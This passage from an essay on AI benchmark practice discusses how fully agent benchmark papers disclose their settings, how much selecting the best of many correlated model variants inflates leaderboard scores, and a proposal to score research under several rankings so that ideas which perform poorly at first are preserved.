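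Present practice falls well short of this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the study *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after they couldn't work out why two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. They scored twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark version, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The four older benchmarks averaged 0.66 and the eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave any cost, so a reader can't tell a single attempt from the best of a thousand. One auditor did all the scoring, and the scores measure openness rather than accuracy, so a fully documented result can still come from a model trained on the test.

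Critics of selective submission often ask developers to say how many variants they tested. Readers could tell from the number that selection had taken place, but not how much it had inflated the score. Variants of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, so the errors in their scores are correlated, and picking the best variant inflates the score less than if the errors were independent. With 27 equally good variants, the best score is on average about 2.0 standard deviations too high if the errors are independent, but only about 1.3 if they have a correlation of 0.56.

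Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how large a lead must be to count as good evidence after such a search. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. An outsider can't narrow this range without data on the discarded variants, and even with the data, the answer depends on the method. For one family of five models, the correlation was 0.46 when the researchers treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects of the MMLU benchmark as the random sample.

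They then checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models. For 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be good evidence even if its developer had tested only one variant. Disclosing the number of variants tested would change nothing for those pairs, and a buyer could reasonably treat the two models as tied. The number does matter for the first-place model, whose lead would still be good evidence if its developer had tested 13 to 17 variants, depending on how similar they were, but not if it had tested 27. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates lowers that limit.

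A declared number of variants is also hard to verify, because a developer can test hundreds of them against a public benchmark on its own computers without submitting any. Yang and Chen's method assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results. The number can't be used to tell whether the developer kept adjusting them in response to the scores, or whether there was contamination or training on the test task. Leaderboard operators could learn more by asking for every variant's score. They could also retest the chosen model on new questions, which removes the luck involved in selecting the highest score, even if the number of variants is unknown.

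Disclosure slows the spread of gaming only if buyers act on what is disclosed. If they reward the paperwork itself, disclosure becomes another proxy to game. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens likewise warn that scientists might adopt the outward signs of open practice without the rigour those signs are meant to show.

### Several rankings instead of one

Rules that rely on audits and disclosure still select for one kind of success. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues against this, less because of gaming than because good ideas can score badly at first. The paper borrows the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another, as when jaw bones of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. An idea can be reused in this way only if someone preserves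 it while it looks uncompetitive.

Neural networks are their main example. In the late 1990s, a rival method called support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day, and most of the field moved to it. A few researchers kept working on neural networks, which overtook support vector machines once there was enough data and computing power.

To protect such work, Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences score papers under several systems, such as one that rewards novelty and one that rewards benchmark results, and accept the best from each. Conferences could choose at random among papers of nearly equal merit. Lotfi and colleagues also want temporary funding and venues for research that can't yet compete on benchmarks, with a later check on what it produced.

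The main reply is that shared benchmarks let researchers compare progress. Before the late 1980s, AI researchers had many competing theories and no agreed way to tell which worked better, and the field went through cycles of hype and disappointment. Common tests let laboratories build on one another's results and let funders see what they were paying for. Lotfi and colleagues accept this and would keep benchmarks, but they argue that the tests could pick out neural networks only because earlier researchers had kept working on them without good scores. They think the case for variety is strongest in areas such as safety and interpretability, where nobody has established that benchmark results track what people want.

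Lotfi and colleagues' historical evidence is one-sided, because every neglected idea they name eventually succeeded. Nobody can count the ideas that failed because of benchmarks, or the protected projects that would have failed anyway. They concede both points, and compare their proposal to preserving species without knowing which will prove useful. They also cite Kevin Zollman's model of scientific communities, in which less connected groups agree more slowly but are more likely to reach the right answer.

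Adding rankings, like adding tests, makes each one less worth gaming but gives developers more results to choose from. A system with a one-in-ten chance of reaching the top tenth of each of five unrelated rankings has a 41% chance of reaching it in at least one, and its developer can advertise that result and ignore the rest. Funders can limit this by fixing in advance how much money depends on each ranking. Buyers can decide which ranking matches their work before they look at which systems lead it.
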